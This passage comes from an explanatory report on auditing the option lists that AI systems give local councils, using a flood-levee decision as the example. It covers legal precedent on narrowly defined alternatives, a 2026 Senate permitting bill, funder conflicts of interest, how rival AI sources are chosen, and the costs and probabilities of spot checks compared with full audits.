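Agencies can still lose in court if they define the problem too narrowly. WilmerHale describes an Alaska case in which the Forest Service built assumptions about future growth into its statement of purpose. The court held that this effectively decided the outcome in advance and ruled out reasonable alternatives. A council could make the same mistake by asking an AI system how to protect every house where it stands, which would rule out buyouts by definition. Every rival system given the same question would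 leave them out too, so the auditor should examine the question before collecting any lists.

Agencies also need to explain why they dropped an alternative. Environmental Law Reporter's *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. U.S. Dept. of the Interior* summarises a case in which the Bureau of Land Management, when permitting oil and gas drilling, dropped two alternatives, slower development and lower greenhouse gas emissions, without further analysis. The court set aside the bureau's environmental review and its decision. In a flood audit, the written reason for each screened-out option serves a similar purpose.

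Congress may narrow the range further. A bill introduced on September 30, 2026, would require every alternative except no action to meet both the project's purpose and need and its sponsor's goals, according to National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (2026). If the sponsor's goal were to build a levee, this test could exclude buyouts.

The Senate passed the bill on November 20 and sent it to the House, according to *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, a tracker run by the parks website More Than Just Parks. National Law Review's *Senate Negotiators Reach Agreement on Permitting Reform Text* (2026) explains that the sponsors had planned to amend the text, so the limit on alternatives may have changed before the Senate passed it.

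### Who pays, and who chooses the rivals

An auditor also influences which options the council sees. If the council adds the six confirmed exclusions to its original eight options, it will choose from 14, and the auditor will have selected the rivals that could propose the new ones. Selecting rivals can produce a convenient result without anyone falsifying anything. A provider that pays for an audit of its own system might prefer rivals that resemble that system, because they will find few omissions, while a competitor might prefer rivals that differ from it as much as possible.

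The Bali audit's funder, Norly, had a commercial interest in the results. To guard against bias, Pitenin froze the data before running the statistical models, documented later changes and limited Norly's marketing to effect sizes that appear in the paper. These steps make it harder to adjust the analysis to suit the funder, but a funder can still choose a question whose likely answers all help its business.

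Conflicts can arise without a commercial sponsor. Flathers and colleagues received no specific funding for their study, but they wrote the lists of treatments and used Anthropic's Claude Code to look for missing entries. Nine of the 41 audited models were Anthropic's. A treatment that Claude tends to overlook could therefore be missing from both its answers and the list the models rated. This risk is probably small, because the researchers started from their own knowledge and outside references, and specialists reviewed the lists. Searching for gaps with a model that isn't in the audit would still be safer.

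The council should pay for the flood audit because it needs the answer, but it shouldn't choose all the rival sources, since some councillors may already favour the levee. It could let riverside residents, taxpayers uphill and the system's provider each nominate one source, then publish the choices before anyone writes a list. The auditor's fee should not depend on how many exclusions the audit finds. Payment per exclusion would encourage the auditor to split options and accept weak ones, while a provider that could withhold payment might lead the auditor to report too few.

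### Spot checks and full audits

A council that uses AI for many small decisions can't spend $1,400 on auditing each one. Suppose the low-case audit has a 5% chance of finding an option that changes the decision, and the high-case audit has a 10% chance. The low-case audit is then worth its $1,400 cost if a changed decision would gain the council more than $28,000 on average. The high-case audit costs about $9,000 more, and the extra spending is worthwhile if the average gain is above about $180,000. These percentages are invented, but after a few audits a council could replace them with figures from its own record.

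Below the lower threshold, the auditor can check a random sample of menus. A spot check might use one list from a rival AI, a few repeated answers from the audited system and an hour of one person's time. If 10% of menus have a serious omission and a spot check detects half of those, checking 20 menus gives a 64% chance of finding at least one serious omission. The audited system's provider shouldn't know which menus will be in the sample.

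Spot checks that compare only AI-generated lists will miss options that all the models overlook, so a few checks should include someone with local knowledge. When a spot check finds a serious omission, the auditor should look for the same gap in similar decisions before deciding whether a full audit is necessary.

Some decisions need a full audit even if the average gain looks small, because they are hard to reverse or because most of the harm may fall on a small group, such as the 1,000 households by the river. A city can add pumps next year, but it can't easily move a levee or restore demolished houses. For these decisions, the auditor should calculate V separately for the people who would be most affected and include some of them on the panel.
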